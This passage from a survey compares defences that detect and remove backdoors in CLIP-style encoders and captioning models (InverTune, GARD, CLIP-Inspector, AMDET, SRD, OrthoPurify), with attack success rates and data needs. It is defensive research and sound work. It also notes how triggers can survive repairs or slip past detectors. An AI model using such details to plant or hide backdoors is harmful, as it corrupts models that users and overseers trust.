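Newer repairs use less clean data because they first look for where the model is vulnerable. InverTune searches for a single small change that, when added to any picture, makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, and notes which class gains the most. In a model with "mushroom" as the target, the share of pictures classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next-largest rise, for a closely related fungus, was 2 points. InverTune then reconstructs a pattern that makes the model choose the class it identified. Finally, it retrains only the neurons that react most to the pattern, so that they respond to a picture with the pattern as they do to the same picture without it.

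InverTune, a method by Sun and colleagues, lowered a patch's success rate on ResNet-50 from 87.7% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.1%. The defender needs the model's weights, 50,000 clean pictures and a list of class descriptions. The defender doesn't need to know the attack's target because InverTune works it out, but this is also the method's weak point, since it can identify the wrong target. When Wang and colleagues tested it against a trigger spread over the whole picture, it identified "screen" when the target was "banana".

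GARD repairs the encoder without guessing the attacker's trigger. For each clean picture, it searches for a faint change to the whole picture and a 32×32 patch that move the embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to give the changed pictures the same embeddings as the originals, and repeats the search as the model improves. The patch it finds doesn't have to look like the attacker's or be in the same place. The defender needs the model's weights and about 20,000 clean pictures with matching texts.

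Wang and colleagues compared five repairs on the same vision transformer with a patch backdoor. Before any repair, the attack success rate was 99.9% and clean accuracy was 60.0%.

| Repair | Clean data in the main test | Success left | Clean accuracy | Success left with 20,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 500,000 pairs | 44.1% | 56.4% | 99.7% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 31.5% | 54.9% | 99.8% |
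| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 41.2% | 54.7% | 98.0% |
| InverTune | 50,000 pictures | 6.1% | 57.3% | 7.9% |
| GARD | 20,000 pictures | 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.1% |

The last column puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because their designers assumed far more data. PAR also did much better with ResNet-50 in the main test, leaving 1.0%. GARD left less than 1% for all six attacks on both encoders, though with ResNet-50 it lowered clean accuracy from 58.9% to 53.4% for the patch attack. Singh et al. and Sun et al. both report that triggers optimised for persistence can survive some repairs.

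A defender who already knows the trigger and target can do something simpler. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) first makes the problem worse, by training the backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered pictures with the attacker's label. The resulting change in the weights points in the direction of the backdoor, and the method subtracts it:

θ_repaired = θ − α (θ′ − θ)

Here θ is the backdoored weights, θ′ is the weights after the extra training, and α is the size of the step, which the defender tunes on a small validation set. For a patch trigger on ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 2.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A defender who doesn't have the real trigger can use a reconstructed one and a little clean data. In that setting, the method kept just over 90% of clean accuracy.

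Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, choose clean data based on which labels the attack appears to target. They use the poisoned CLIP model to list the objects in a picture, then check whether a separate segmentation model, which outlines objects, finds each of them. If CLIP lists an umbrella and the segmentation model finds none, "umbrella" is a suspected target. This flagged 87% to 90% of triggered pictures. They then tune the model as CleanCLIP does, using clean pairs with more examples of the affected labels.

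The gain over CleanCLIP was small. On the model trained on 3 million pairs, the attack still succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for CleanCLIP, and on the 400-million-pair model it succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 17%. Clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher in both cases. The method used 100,000 and 250,000 clean pairs, exactly as many as CleanCLIP, although the paper calls it efficient. It also assumes that the defender has the weights, the segmentation model and pictures carrying the trigger, which is a demanding requirement for someone who has only downloaded a model.

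### Testing a model without its training data

Before repairing a model, a buyer may want to know whether it has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each picture, so checking the encoders would not reveal a backdoor.

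For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint change that makes unrelated pictures match that class. This should be easy for the attacker's target and hard for other classes. The score for a class c is

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

where the first term says how far the success rate of the change lies above the average for all classes, in standard deviations, and the second does the same for the loss that remained after the search. If the highest score lies at least two standard deviations above the mean score, the method reports a backdoor and names the class.

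The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The 50 apparently comprised four backdoored models and one clean one for each of ten datasets, so labelling every model as backdoored would have been right 40 times. The AUC of 97.3% is more convincing, especially as two older methods scored 49.5% and 68.7%. However, the fixed threshold looks too low. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, at least one would exceed the threshold about two times in three. Jindal and colleagues recommend that defenders who have models known to be clean or backdoored use them to set the threshold.

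The defender needs the weights, 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a list of classes that includes the target. The reconstructed trigger also helps repair the model. Training on pictures that carried it, with their correct labels, brought the attack's success rate below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But none of the four attacks used a small opaque patch, and the search for the trigger can change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, so it is unclear whether it would find a checkerboard patch.

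In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present AMDET, a detector for triggers in text. They noticed that a trigger word in a backdoored text encoder makes the embeddings of all the other words in the sentence unusually similar. AMDET searches for an artificial word embedding that has this effect on any sentence. In tests on 3,600 models, it reached an F1 score of 89.9% (F1 penalises both missed backdoors and false alarms) and took about five minutes per model. The defender needs the weights, about 4,000 texts and a reference model that is presumed clean, but doesn't need to know the trigger or target. AMDET doesn't examine the image encoder, so it can't detect trigger patches.

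AMDET also found features in OpenAI's original CLIP model that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. The accidental birthday-cake trigger was similar. AMDET filters out such features by checking how the loss changes around them. This makes sense for someone looking for an attacker, but a user who only cares whether the model can malfunction might prefer to know about them.

### Repairing models that write captions

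Caption-writing models are also hard to repair. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), training a backdoored LLaVA-1.5 on clean captions only reduced the share of patched pictures that produced the attacker's text from 99.4% to 98.4%.

One way to repair a poisoned model is to retrain it on altered pictures. *SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a program by trial and error to place red blocks on pictures, rewarding it when the resulting caption reads fluently and stays close in meaning to one from a clean model. The program then covers parts of every picture in the suspect dataset, and the defender retrains the backdoored model on the result. Against one attack on COCO, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6%, and performance on ordinary pictures fell by up to 10%. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need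 the whole training set and a clean captioning model for the reward.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* works on the weights instead. Its method, OrthoPurify, takes the difference between the suspect model's weights and the original, publicly available ones, and uses a standard decomposition to break it into a few main directions of change. In the backdoored models, most of these directions were within 30 degrees of those that clean fine-tuning produces, but one was more than 70 degrees away. The paper calls this direction hijacked because it serves the backdoor instead of the task.

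A defender has no clean version of the suspect model to compare with, so OrthoPurify makes a rough one by training the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The main directions settle within the first few steps, long before the model is any good. OrthoPurify then removes every direction more than 50 degrees from the clean ones:

W_repaired = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

W stands for the suspect weights, ΔW for their difference from the original weights, and the columns of D for the hijacked directions. If clean training changed the weights only along (1, 0) and the suspect model also changed along (0, 1), the formula would erase the change along (0, 1) and keep the change along (1, 0).

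OrthoPurify reduced the success rate of six attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD, to 0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in captioning and in question answering. For the patch trigger on LLaVA-1.5, the quality score for ordinary captions rose slightly, from 121.5 to 125.9. But after LLaVA-1.5 was repaired from VLOOD, its question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. On Qwen3-VL, VLOOD's training had left captions with a quality score of 25, and OrthoPurify didn't restore them.

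OrthoPurify largely preserved the performance of models without a backdoor, so a defender can use it as a precaution. It needs only a handful of clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger or target, but it does require a set of original weights that the defender trusts. If the web data used to train those weights already contained the poisoned captions, both models would have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would hide it.
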